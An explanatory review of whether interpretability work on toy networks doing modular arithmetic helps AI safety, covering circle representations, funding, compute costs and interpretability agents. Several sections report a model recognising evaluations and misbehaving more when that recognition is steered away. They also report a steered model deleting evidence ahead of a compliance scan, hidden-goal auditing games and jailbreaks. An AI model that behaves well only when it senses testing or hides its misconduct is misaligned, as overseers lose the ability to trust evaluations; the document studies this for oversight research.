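| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, trained further on sums | Remove long or short waves | Accuracy falls from 99.7% to 5.9% or 27.1% |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Replace the inputs of important neurons with fitted waves | About 75% of the performance with the real inputs |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Replace everything outside the circuit with averages | 96% of the right answer's relative score remains |
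| Engels and colleagues | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Keep only a point on the circle | In early layers, almost the effect of replacing the whole activation |

The 96% is the highest figure but the least informative about the algorithm. It shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the parts of the model that do arithmetic, but those parts would score just as well if they used the clock algorithm. The first test shows that GPT-2-XL needs the waves, but not how it combines them. The second test replaces the real values inside the model with the fitted waves, so its 75% comes closest to measuring how good the explanation is.

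Even that figure leaves a quarter of the performance unexplained, and a partly wrong explanation can still fit well, as the clock formula does for a pizza network.

### Symmetry in ordinary text

Marchetti and colleagues argue that natural data, like a group table, is full of symmetry. They give the example that reordering the words in a sentence sometimes preserves its meaning and sometimes doesn't. The worry about algebraic tasks is that a group table is perfectly regular, while real regularities are noisy and have exceptions. Even whole numbers are irregular in a language model. GPT-J, for example, represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, with a sharp break at 100.

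Circles can survive a good deal of irregularity, and the reason lies in the statistics of text. Gupta and colleagues cite work from 2026 by Karkada and colleagues and by Prieto and colleagues on how regularities in the data can produce such shapes. A simplified case shows why. Let f(d) measure how similar the contexts of two days are when the days are d apart, and suppose it is the same for every such pair. Then any wave around the week satisfies

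Σⱼ f(i − j) cos(2πkj/7) = λₖ cos(2πki/7), where λₖ = Σ_d f(d) cos(2πkd/7).

Averaging over similar days only rescales the wave. The waves are therefore the basic patterns in the table of similarities, and λₖ measures how strong each one is.

In an invented example, each day of the week has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours, 0.2 with days two away and 0.1 with days three away. The constant pattern, which only reflects that all seven are days, has strength 2.6. The sine and cosine that go once around the week have strength 1.35, and the faster waves have 0.54 and 0.30. A model with room for only the strongest differences between days would keep the slow sine and cosine, which put the days on a circle in calendar order.

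Suppose Saturday and Sunday are an exception, and their contexts have a similarity of 0.7 instead of the 0.5 shared by other neighbouring days. By a standard result in linear algebra, no pattern's strength changes by more than 0.2, so the two patterns that make up the circle stay above 1.15 and all the faster ones stay below 0.75. The circle is distorted but remains the strongest difference between days. The exception would have to change the similarity by more than 0.4 before the two kinds of pattern could become equally strong.

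This means that circles don't need perfect symmetry. But theories of how circles form in toy networks may explain little about how they form in language models, because the cause is different. A toy network starts with unrelated symbols, and the addition task forces it to arrange them. In a language model, the arrangement can come from word statistics before the model has to add. When GPT-2-XL was trained on addition from scratch, it didn't develop the waves, which supports this explanation.

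A model can also have a circle without using it for arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues (2026) on models that represent cyclic concepts on a circle but don't compute with it. GPT-2 seems to be one such model. It has circles for days and months, but in tests by Engels and colleagues it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months, which is about what random guessing would achieve. A circle in a language model is therefore not evidence of the toy algorithm unless intervening on the circle changes the model's answers.

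### Algebra beyond groups

Researchers have also made the toy tasks less tidy, for example by dropping the requirement that every element have an inverse. In multiplication modulo 6, both 1 × 2 and 4 × 2 leave remainder 2, so knowing the product and the second factor isn't enough to recover the first. The matrix algorithm for groups uses each candidate's inverse to score it, but here some candidates have none.

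In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on such tables, mainly modulo 165. They propose that the network sorts the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Within each class, multiplication does form a group. Modulo 6, for example, 2 and 4 form a group with identity 4, since 4 × 2 ≡ 2 and 4 × 4 ≡ 4. The network first determines which class the product belongs to, then compares candidates within that class using inverses that are valid only there.

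In each of the larger classes, a small share of the possible frequencies held over 94% of the embeddings' Fourier energy. Chen and colleagues also report that the local waves explain a large part of the network's scores. They studied only moduli with no repeated prime factor, which guarantees that every class is a group. The result shows that the network can divide an irregular table into regular pieces, but each piece is still an exact group.

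Another way is to put the algebra inside a larger task. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", modulo 59. The network has to look up the value of b before adding. A modified induction circuit finds the value, and the final MLP layer adds it to the other number using Fourier features. The same MLP does the addition whether the problem contains variables or only numbers. When Exoo and colleagues ran that part of the network by itself on every pair of numbers, it was right 99.94% of the time.

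The network was also more than 99% accurate on two kinds of problem it had not seen in training. The first used number pairs withheld from training, about 30% of the total, and the second put certain variables in positions where they had never appeared. The network learned in stages, starting with addition between plain numbers and handling variables later. The researchers analyzed only a single training run in detail, but they expect the analysis to hold for others.

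This makes the toy usefully closer to a language model, since GPT-J also uses attention heads to fetch the two numbers and MLP layers to add them. An algebraic circuit can evidently take its inputs from other circuits, and researchers can study it separately. But neither study includes the noise of natural data. A table in which most entries follow the group and the network has to memorise some exceptions would be a closer match, because it would show whether the circle and the list of exceptions stay separate.

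### Whether the toy results helped researchers look

Knowing the toy results did help researchers study language models. Engels and colleagues based their questions about days and months on earlier work on circles in modular arithmetic, though they write that studies of toy networks and of language models had mostly been disconnected. Kantamneni and Tegmark took their four-step account from Nanda and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues compared the waves they found with those in the modular addition network.

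Researchers might have found the circles without the toy results. Engels and colleagues grouped GPT-2's features into 1,000 clusters and ranked them by how hard each was to split into simpler parts. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The team had already spotted these clusters by eye, but a researcher who had never heard of modular addition would have seen them by going through the top 30. Earlier studies of language models had also found hints, including features for numbers with the same last digit and a helix in how GPT-2 represents a word's position. The toy results probably brought the discovery forward by a year or two at most.

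Expectations can also mislead researchers. Someone who knows the clock algorithm will fit waves to a model's neurons, and waves can fit many things. Nikankin and colleagues started instead by plotting when individual neurons were active, and they arrived at a different description of some of the same models. The best protection is to compare the fit with those of rival descriptions of the same size, such as the polynomial and the shuffled helix in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests.

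### Numbers and calendars as exceptions

Numbers and calendars are unusual because people gave them a cyclic structure. The week repeats after seven days by convention, and the last digit repeats after ten because we write numbers in base 10. How a model handles numbers also depends on how its text is split into tokens. The models in these studies receive a small number as a single token. Others, such as Gemma-2-9B, receive one digit at a time, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that these models must need extra steps to combine the digits.

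Engels and colleagues found few other features that clearly needed more than one dimension. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare, whether they need more than two dimensions, or whether their method misses them. Gupta and colleagues list studies of curved or otherwise structured representations of colours, places, historical times and a model's beliefs about a hidden state. In 2025, Anthropic researchers also described curved representations that a language model uses to decide where to break a line of text. Curved representations therefore seem fairly common.

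Most of these shapes don't come with a group, however. Combining two colours or two cities doesn't give a third according to a fixed table, and the length of a line is a count that doesn't wrap around. The general lesson that a feature may need several directions still applies to them, but the Fourier algorithm, the matrices and the cosets don't, because there is no group operation to compute.

This limits how useful the arithmetic results are to an auditor. In the earlier streetlight example, the chance of transfer has to mean the chance that something useful for safety transfers. Language models use circles to count days, which makes it more likely that toy networks and large models have something in common, but this is little evidence about whether a plan to deceive has any algebraic structure.

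A fairer test would start with a prediction about a concept other than numbers or dates, such as who holds what in a story where people swap objects. If five people each hold a different object and repeatedly trade, keeping track of who holds what means composing permutations of five objects, the same task that Chughtai et al., Stander et al., and Wu et al. studied in toy networks. Researchers could write down what the matrix and coset accounts each predict for a language model following such a story, then intervene on the model's activations to see whether either account is right.

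## Whether the results have helped work on frontier models

Anthropic has audited frontier models by examining their internals, without using any group theory. Developers describe such work in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to explain how they tested it. Tracing the interpretability methods in recent cards back to their origins would show whether algebraic tasks were part of their development.

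### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a 2025 audit that Anthropic believed was the first of its kind on a frontier language model. In ordinary tests, Anthropic had put the model in 100 invented situations designed to tempt it into bad behaviour. The model never took the bad action, but in more than 80% of its responses it wrote that the situation looked like a test, which made the good result suspect.

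A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in ordinary use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that recognising tests accounted for part of the model's low deception rates. Anthropic could have ignored every response that mentioned a test, but that would work only if the model always mentioned the tests it recognised.

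Anthropic therefore looked inside the model for signs that it recognized the tests. It trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. The latents whose activity had grown most on the tests included ones for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. For the 100 tempting situations, Anthropic measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so the model's own remarks about being tested couldn't have caused the increase.

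The next step was to suppress the recognition by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations or subtracting one from them. Researchers can make such a vector from two prompts:

v = (activations after "this is a test") − (activations after "this is an ordinary conversation").

The prompts here are simplified. During the evaluation, the researchers subtract αv from the activations h at every position in the text. The coefficient α sets the strength of the subtraction.

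Anthropic tried 14 vectors, four from pairs of prompts and ten from the sparse autoencoder. All 14 made the model mention tests less often. Some had no effect on its actions, but most of the others raised the rate of bad actions to between 1% and 5%, and the strongest raised it to 8–9%. Ten randomly chosen autoencoder vectors of the same size as the first ten produced no bad actions, which is good evidence that the effect didn't come merely from disturbing the model.

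People often summarise the result as a change from 0% to roughly 8%, but 8% is not the model's true rate of misbehaviour. It is about the highest figure from 14 attempts, and it varied between tests:

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Bad actions without steering | Bad actions with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting situations | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
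| Opportunities for financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the tempting situations and over 40% of the sabotage ones. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained some but not all of the new model's improvement.

In one of the tempting situations, the model learned from company emails that a compliance scan might expose its misconduct, and a maintenance window gave it a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a record. The model normally refused and said nothing about a test. When Anthropic subtracted one of the prompt-based vectors, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Recognising a test may thus affect behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. But the steered model deleted the files without writing any reasoning, so the steering may instead have impaired its judgement. The vectors could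 also mix recognition of tests with something about ethics. Anthropic thought this less likely, because the prompts used to make them don't refer to good or bad behaviour.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team regards this audit as a model for useful work. It noted that sparse autoencoders did not beat simple steering, though it would have expected them to give a cleaner direction for an abstract idea such as "this is a test". The autoencoder was useful for showing that the model's internal signs of recognition had grown during training. In longer conversations, a vector from the autoencoder and one from a pair of prompts each increased several kinds of worrying behaviour.

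One critic of interpretability has argued that researchers can already predict a network's behaviour by running it, and that they can't make partial progress on determining whether a model is scheming. The audit answers the first point well, because running the model on the tests had given a misleadingly clean result. It also casts doubt on the second point, because steering showed researchers how much to trust that result, even though it didn't settle whether the model was safe.

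### Where the methods came from

No step in the audit depended on an algebraic task. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, places them in a wider family of algorithms for decomposing data, called sparse dictionary learning. The toy models of superposition are part of this method's history, but they did not involve groups.

An early demonstration of steering also used a toy network. Researchers subtracted a vector from the activations of a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes, then used similar vectors on GPT-2-XL. The method only requires comparing activations in two situations, so knowing the Fourier algorithm would not have made it easier to invent.

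Anthropic also exaggerated the differences between two versions of the model by changing the scores for each possible next token:

exaggerated score = new score + α × (new score − old score).

This made the model mention tests more often and earlier in its responses. In one case, it recognised a test that the ordinary version had not mentioned. Anthropic credits the technique to Aranguri and McGrath, who published it in 2025 as a way to find rare unwanted behaviour.

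In February 2026, Anthropic used activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders to assess Claude Opus 4.6. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the same audit, Anthropic used a related method that turns activations into written explanations, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

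In April, Anthropic monitored samples of Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts using autoencoder latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, according to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card. Anthropic also used gradients to find the latents that most affected the model's output, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes. In June, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses of Mythos 5 indicated that the model was aware, while taking reckless or destructive actions, that they were transgressive. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 included analysis of the model's internals in its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment was.

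Anthropic again used steering to suppress Opus 4.6's recognition that it was being tested. The model became modestly more likely to follow harmful instructions, while other tests showed limited effects. Anthropic suggested that recognising tests might be part of how the model identifies misuse, in which case the same protection might operate in real use. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought this should not be very hard to check.

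| Method | Use in the audits | Main origins |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | comparing versions of a model, monitoring training | dictionary learning, toy models of superposition |
| Steering vectors | suppressing recognition of tests | comparing activations in a maze network and language models |
| Exaggerated score differences | making changes during training easier to see | comparing the outputs of two language models |
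| Attribution graphs | linking features into circuits | circuit research on image and language models |
| Activation oracles | asking questions about activations | training language models to interpret activations |

Developers have also begun to consider probes, which are statistical classifiers that detect particular information in a model's activations. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda described research in which probes identified harmful requests even when a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, had stopped the model from refusing them. Probes take little enough computation to run every time someone uses a model. They can be as simple as a linear regression, and Nanda said that they "significantly predate mech interp".

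So none of the methods in the table came directly from work on algebraic tasks, and neither did probes. This evidence comes mainly from one developer, and a system card doesn't list everything that influenced the people who wrote it. For example, a researcher may have learned from modular addition to distrust a simple explanation, and no card would mention it. But if work on algebraic tasks had produced an important tool, it should have appeared somewhere in these audits.

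### Two judgements of the grokking paper

In an annotated list of favourite papers, Nanda wrote that "nothing important in mech interp has properly built on" his own analysis of modular addition. He also called its results gorgeous and described it as perhaps the only truly rigorous reverse engineering in the field. He changed this to one of the most rigorous after a reader pointed to comparable work, including the clock and pizza paper.

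Open Philanthropy (2025), which funds AI safety research, was more positive in its request for research proposals. It said the grokking work had led to a good deal of follow-on research and given researchers a valuable test bed.

Both can be right, because a paper can lead to many others without any of them becoming important to the whole field. Most of the follow-on work, such as the disputes over group composition and the tests of circuit efficiency, stayed close to the original setting. It raised the standard of proof, as a good test bed should, but it didn't change how developers audit language models.

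Nanda's remark also dates from 2024, before Kantamneni and Tegmark used his four-step account to study addition in language models. That study did build on his paper. It taught researchers something about how language models represent numbers, but it hasn't helped anyone decide whether a model is safe, so its importance depends on which of these is the goal.

### Whether success on a toy network predicts success elsewhere

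A test bed is useful to alignment if a method's performance there says something about its performance on a language model. Few methods have had a thorough trial in both places, and the results are mixed:

| Method | On small networks | On language models |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | recovered simple toy features almost exactly | found many readable features, but mostly did not give more robust classifiers |
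| Local Interaction Basis | found features for groups of frequencies in modular addition | brought no substantial improvement in interpretability |
| Proofs of accuracy | gave good bounds for about half of the group networks | need a more complete explanation than anyone has |
| Fitting waves to activations | explained most of a modular addition network's scores | helped identify how models represent numbers |

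The Local Interaction Basis is the clearest case of a method that did well on modular addition but disappointed on language models. Fitting waves is the clearest success, but it worked on sums, which resemble the original task. Sparse autoencoders fall in between, because good results on toy data correctly suggested that they could find features in larger models but did not show which practical tasks those features would be good for.

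A method's failure on a toy network is probably more informative than its success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of new methods would work on language models. Suppose also that 95% of the methods that would work pass a toy test, but so do 60% of those that wouldn't. A method that passes then has a 28% chance of working on language models, and one that fails has a 3% chance. Such a test can rule out bad methods with little effort, but passing it is only weak evidence that a method is good.

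This use has a precedent outside neural networks. In one study, researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to an old microprocessor whose workings they fully understood. The methods produced plausible accounts that failed to explain how the processor works, which gave neuroscientists good reason to doubt the accounts those methods produce of brains.

It is harder to know which algorithm a neural network uses, as the disputes over group composition showed. Researchers can force a network to learn a chosen algorithm, as InterpBench does with a collection of small transformers, but the network may then not resemble a normally trained one. Algebraic tasks are a compromise, because training is fairly ordinary and the mathematics narrows down the possible algorithms.

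Language models can now also provide test cases with known answers. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that most teams succeeded and that a team with access to a sparse autoencoder won easily. One weakness of the exercise was that the teams could search training data that included some obviously suspicious documents. Still, a planted goal, like Casper's planted backdoors, is close to what an auditor looks for. Algebraic tasks therefore have a strong competitor for testing auditing tools, one that did not exist when Nanda began his analysis.

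### Casper's challenges and the training of researchers

Algebraic tasks might also help indirectly by teaching people to reverse-engineer networks. Casper had complained that researchers chose tasks whose solutions they could guess, so in 2023 he set two challenges in which he chose the tasks himself. He published two small trained networks, an image classifier and a transformer, and asked people to work out the rules he had used to label their training data. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both by studying the networks by hand, forming hypotheses from the patterns they saw, and testing them.

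Their success shows that skilled people can sometimes recover a rule that somebody else has hidden in a small network. It is weak evidence that algebraic tasks are good training for researchers, because nobody compared the solvers with people who had learned on language models. Casper himself called both challenges "completely toy" and said future ones should not be.

One reader thought Casper went too far. The reader argued that toy problems let more people contribute, take fewer resources to try repeatedly, and let researchers work on one part of a difficulty at a time. Researchers can also use them to try an immature method before anyone invests heavily in it, the reader said. Casper replied by pointing to his earlier criticisms. The reader's argument is convincing for the early stages of a method, but it assumes that researchers will drop methods that don't scale.

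The modular addition result has also influenced people's careers. The reader who questioned Nanda's claim about rigour said the result had drawn them into the field, and they went on to work on proofs of network performance. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the analysis had particularly inspired him. Together with Chris Olah's earlier work on image models, it made him think researchers might come to understand everything important in a neural network. He still believes it was right to find out how far they could get, but says this ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well".

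Nanda's experience makes the benefit to researchers hard to judge. A beautiful result may attract talented people but also make them too optimistic about completely understanding models. His skills and interest proved useful after he changed his mind about that goal. But Olah's work on image models had already attracted him to the field, so he might well have become an interpretability researcher without working on modular addition.

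### What would have happened without algebraic tasks

The methods in the audits would almost certainly exist even if nobody had trained a network on a group operation. Probes are older than the field. Sparse autoencoders were developed for other reasons, and activation oracles require a capable language model. Steering and score comparison use operations as simple as subtraction. At most, algebraic tasks could have helped these tools by bringing a few people into the field sooner or making them more careful.

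Without work on toy tasks, other contributions would have been more likely to come late or not at all. Researchers might have taken longer to find ways to measure a circuit's progress inside a model during training, or to learn how easily a wrong explanation passes an ablation test. Developers could use both, but the audits described above don't show that they have.

### "Not yet" and "never"

Interpretability research can take years to become useful. "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al.) appeared in 2022, and Anthropic used sparse autoencoders in an audit of a frontier model three years later. The paper on modular addition appeared in 2023, and slightly more than three years have passed without a comparable use of its results. This is some evidence against algebraic tasks, but the comparison is unfair because companies put far more labour and computing into sparse autoencoders than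 anyone has put into applying the results about groups.

Better evidence could come from a problem that Anthropic's audit left open. Some of its vectors affected the model's behaviour much more than others, and Anthropic suspects that the representation of "this is a test" is complex and multidimensional. Algebraic networks contain features that need several directions, and researchers know a good deal about what their shapes should be. They could use these networks to develop a method that finds all of a feature's directions together. If that method suppressed recognition of tests better than a single vector made from two prompts, with no more damage to the model's reasoning, an algebraic task would have helped directly with an audit.

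One failure would not show that algebraic tasks can't help, since the method might be bad. A better test would be to rank a dozen interpretability methods by how well they do on group networks and record a prediction of how they will rank at finding planted goals in language models. If the two rankings agree, the toy networks are useful for choosing methods, even if language models contain no groups. If the rankings disagree, and failures on toy networks don't predict failures on language models either, it would be hard to defend algebraic tasks as a test bed for alignment. The case for studying them would then have to rest on what researchers might learn from them about how networks learn.

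## How much to invest, in which tasks, and on what conditions

Few people want to end all research on toy networks or to fund every such project. Those in between want researchers to say what they expect to learn from a toy network and, at some point, to try the result on a language model. A funder has given the most detailed version of this position.

### What funders have asked for

In *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, described 21 areas of technical AI safety in which it wanted research proposals. Longterm Wiki (2026), a site that collects facts about such organisations, lists a budget of roughly $40 million for the request. Favourite areas are marked with a star, and areas where proposals face a high bar are marked with a dagger. Toy models for interpretability have neither mark.

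In its guide, the funder invites two kinds of toy project. One kind builds a toy model to explain something that researchers have seen in language models but don't understand, such as feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder divides one broad feature into several narrow ones. The other kind reverse-engineers a small network completely, as Nanda and colleagues did. For this second kind, the funder worries that researchers may overfit to modular addition and its close relatives, developing methods and expectations that suit few other networks. It therefore wants a wide range of fully explained networks, such as networks that update probabilities as they read a sequence, networks that imitate logic circuits or simple state machines, and tiny language models with simplified architectures. Group tasks could still qualify, since a state machine that tracks a series of swaps is composing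 permutations.

Open Philanthropy sets one eligibility criterion for each kind of project. A proposal to explain a phenomenon must name it and give clear reasons why it is important to understand. A proposal to reverse-engineer a network must choose one that is likely to teach something new about how networks work but is simple enough to explain. A connection to language models is only "nice to have". Ideally, projects on a phenomenon would aim to reach language models eventually, and a reverse-engineered toy network would be related to them in some way.

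By these criteria, modular addition would have been a strong proposal in 2022, when nobody had explained a network trained on it, but it is a weak one now because each new paper leaves less to learn from the task.

Later calls are closer to applications. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability* (2026) sought new methods to detect and mitigate deceptive behaviour in AI models, and offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years. The same funder's *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) offered up to $5 million or more for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier systems. A toy network could be one step in such a project but would probably not be enough alone. Coefficient Giving seems to plan further calls, since MATS's *Coefficient Giving* page lists writing a section of a future one as a task for trainees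 working with Coefficient Giving's technical safety team.

### Shares of effort

Casper and Google DeepMind's team both think exploratory work gets too large a share of effort, but both want some of it to continue. Neither gives a percentage, but the team says the next researcher choosing a direction should probably choose something more practical.

Their advice would differ little in practice. If 40 of 100 interpretability researchers studied toy networks, Casper and Google DeepMind's team would both tell some of them to work on something else, and Open Philanthropy would turn down those who proposed another variant of modular addition. If only five did, none of these positions would require cutting the number to zero. Defenders of ambitious interpretability don't ask the whole field to pursue it either. In the discussion of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter called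 pragmatic interpretability great and asked only that the field not abandon the ambitious kind. Another was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches, provided both kept publishing.

Google DeepMind's two-week limit for showing that a project is worthwhile is much stricter than anything Open Philanthropy asked for. A project to explain how networks imitate state machines might take a year, so it could miss that limit and still meet Open Philanthropy's requirements.

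Any figure for the right share is a judgement. If the $40 million had been split evenly over the 21 areas, toy models would have received about $1.9 million, or just under 5%, although the funder did not promise to divide the money that way. Every position described here is compatible with having roughly one interpretability researcher in twenty work on fully reverse-engineering small networks, with group tasks as a minority of that work.

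### What a toy project costs

The modular addition network takes very little compute to train. A common rule of thumb counts six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token in training and two for each token a finished model processes. By this rule, all 40,000 epochs of Nanda and colleagues' training take about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations. Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google with about nine billion parameters, uses the same number to process roughly 34,000 tokens, the length of a novella.

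The same comparison shows that studying an existing language model needn't be expensive. Researchers can also download sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B instead of training their own. The large difference is in retraining:

| | Network for addition modulo 113 | Open model with 9 billion parameters | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can examine the internals | anyone | anyone with a suitable graphics processor | the developer and people it admits |
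| Training another copy from a new random start | minutes | too expensive for most academic groups | only the developer, at enormous cost |
| Checking every input | under a second | impossible | impossible |

Researchers trained hundreds of networks to study group composition. Nobody could train a large language model that many times to check whether a different random initialization produces a different circuit. Toy networks are therefore a good investment for questions that require many training runs or a check of every input. For other questions, the main investment is the researcher's time, and an hour spent on a toy network could be spent on Gemma instead.

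A toy network with ordinary training can take longer to understand than part of a larger network designed to be interpretable. Nanda's analysis took about three weeks, while Gao writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that a day's work is often enough to understand a circuit in one of his team's sparse language models. That day excludes developing and training the models.

### Training newcomers

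Toy networks are a good way to practise interpretability. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* is a series of monthly challenges, each of which provides the weights of a small trained network and a starter notebook, and asks the learner to work out the network's algorithm. One network counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten, and another finds the largest number in a list. These tasks need no representation theory, so a beginner can spend time on interpretability instead of algebra. Group tasks are a worse choice for most learners unless they already know the mathematics.

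Researchers who succeed on small networks may learn to expect one short formula behind every behaviour and to keep working until everything fits. On a language model, they may then explain only the part that fits a formula and ignore the rest, or waste months trying to make the rest fit.

*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, an essay from September 2026, offers a more useful lesson. It considers the claim that an AI agent knew an action was unauthorised but continued anyway. The author asks whether researchers could find an internal representation of the boundary, whether its strength would predict if the agent stops, and whether it would survive different wording, a different task and a different model. The hardest test is whether changing the representation would make the agent more or less likely to cross the boundary. The author admits that a network doing addition can't answer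 these questions, but practising on one evidently helped the author to ask them.

A course could build on this by having learners spend a week or two on a puzzle and then ask the same questions about an open language model. Google DeepMind's team advises early-career researchers in particular to keep a provisional practical task in view instead of following curiosity alone. Newcomers also have to think about which skills will stay valuable. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* (May 2026) considers that question from the position of someone who has yet to choose a field.

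### If powerful systems come soon

Slow research loses value if the decisions it should inform may come first. Suppose a practical project produces a useful result after one year and a toy project after four. The four years consist of one year of work and a three-year delay before the result is used, which is the time between the toy models of superposition and the use of sparse autoencoders in an audit. If there is a 10% chance each year that the result will come too late, the practical project keeps 90% of its value and the toy project 66%. If the chance is 30%, the practical project keeps 70% and the toy project 24%, so the toy project would have to be almost three times as valuable as the practical one to be worth choosing.

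Some people with short timelines still want ambitious work. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that pragmatic methods are limited, because developers who use an internal warning signal to improve a model also encourage it to hide the signal. Deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would show what had gone wrong. This commenter would call a line of research promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. If AI systems did most of the work, it might take far less than ten years.

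David Demitri Africa published a forecast in 2026 of how long a task AI systems will be able to complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need:

| Case | October 2026 | April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | about 1.25 days | about 2.5 days |
| Middle | about 2 days | about 4–5 days |
| Fast | about 4 days | about 15–18 days |

Nanda's three weeks are about 15 working days. If the forecast also counts working days, AI systems would reach tasks of that length by April 2027 in the fast case, and by roughly the start of 2028 and late 2028 if the other two trends continue. These forecasts are based on tasks with clear instructions and clear criteria for success, and both are less clear when the task is to find an unknown algorithm. Africa expects that in the middle case people could delegate open-ended machine learning experiments by mid-2027, but not a full cycle of research.

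*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research, mainly because capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends less on new insights. The author spent about a week on this forecast and calls it highly uncertain. If the reasoning is right, AI could speed up work on small networks with checkable answers sooner than other safety research, because that work has very clear feedback.

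Some of the work may be worth postponing. If an AI system can reverse-engineer a small network for a few dollars in 2028, there is little point in paying a person to spend months on it now, unless someone needs the answer sooner. People's time is better spent preparing the networks, tests and scores that would let AI systems do such research well.

### AI agents that explain small networks

Agents (language models that plan a task, write code and run it) can already explain some small transformers. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested them on 84 of the InterpBench networks, which have known algorithms for tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. The agent received some inputs and outputs and a list of the components that perform the task. For each component, it made observations, proposed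 a role, designed an intervention to test the proposal and started again if the test refuted it. It then sorted the components into five categories and described the whole task.

| Language model used by the agent | Components in the right category | Tasks described correctly | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
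| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common category would have been right for 44% of components, so the agents learned something from the networks. Their detailed descriptions were weaker, with the best agent earning 59% of the available marks. The circuits were also very small, averaging about two components.

Casper had expected proposing an algorithm to be harder than testing it, but these agents had more trouble with testing. The stronger ones usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed, and failed later because of incomplete test plans, faulty code or unresolved questions. However, Casper thought hypotheses came too easily for simple tasks like these, so the result doesn't show that agents could propose the right algorithm for something nobody understands.

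Agents have a similar weakness on a larger model. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked ten agents to find which of 131,072 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B best matched a given concept, such as Portuguese text. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for features chosen by experts. Agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond only to the right concept (92.9 against 98.9). They were much further behind at finding features that change what the model writes (31.5 against 57.8), and they often misread their own measurements. But agents built on generally more capable models scored higher, which suggests that the gap may shrink without special effort.

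Interpretability agents can start with language models rather than small networks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* that agents which test competing hypotheses explain features in Gemma-2 models better than a single attempt does. Khan and colleagues also gave their agents a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, and the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of the circuit's ten components. Better tools do not automatically help agents. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, activation oracles have not given interpretability agents clear gains.

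Small networks can provide a reliable way to score agents. An agent that has read the published explanation of a circuit can repeat it without investigating anything, which is one reason Haklay (2026) warns against judging agents by whether they reproduce published findings. Modular addition is an especially bad test because so many papers describe the answer. The accuracy bounds that Wu and colleagues computed avoid this problem. An agent could propose an explanation of a new network, turn it into a program and be scored on the accuracy that the program guarantees. Remembering a plausible explanation would earn a high score only if the explanation were true of that network.

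Wu and colleagues could not guarantee 95% accuracy for 55 of their 100 networks, and ARC's AlgZoo contains more unexplained networks. A modest grant could turn these networks into a public test for agents. The test would use the main strength of algebraic tasks, and progress wouldn't take a person another three weeks per network.

### Three sample projects

Recent papers suggest that reverse-engineering networks that add modulo a new number or under a new training condition might mostly reproduce familiar results. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) gave an image-generating model a visual version of the task and found grokking and the familiar trigonometric identities. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with several learning rules, which determine how each weight changes. All of these networks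 scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on a measure that Zhong and colleagues had used to distinguish the clock from the pizza, compared with 0.85 for the earlier clock and 0.17 for the pizza. One rule spread the computation over more frequencies, but the algorithm looked much the same.

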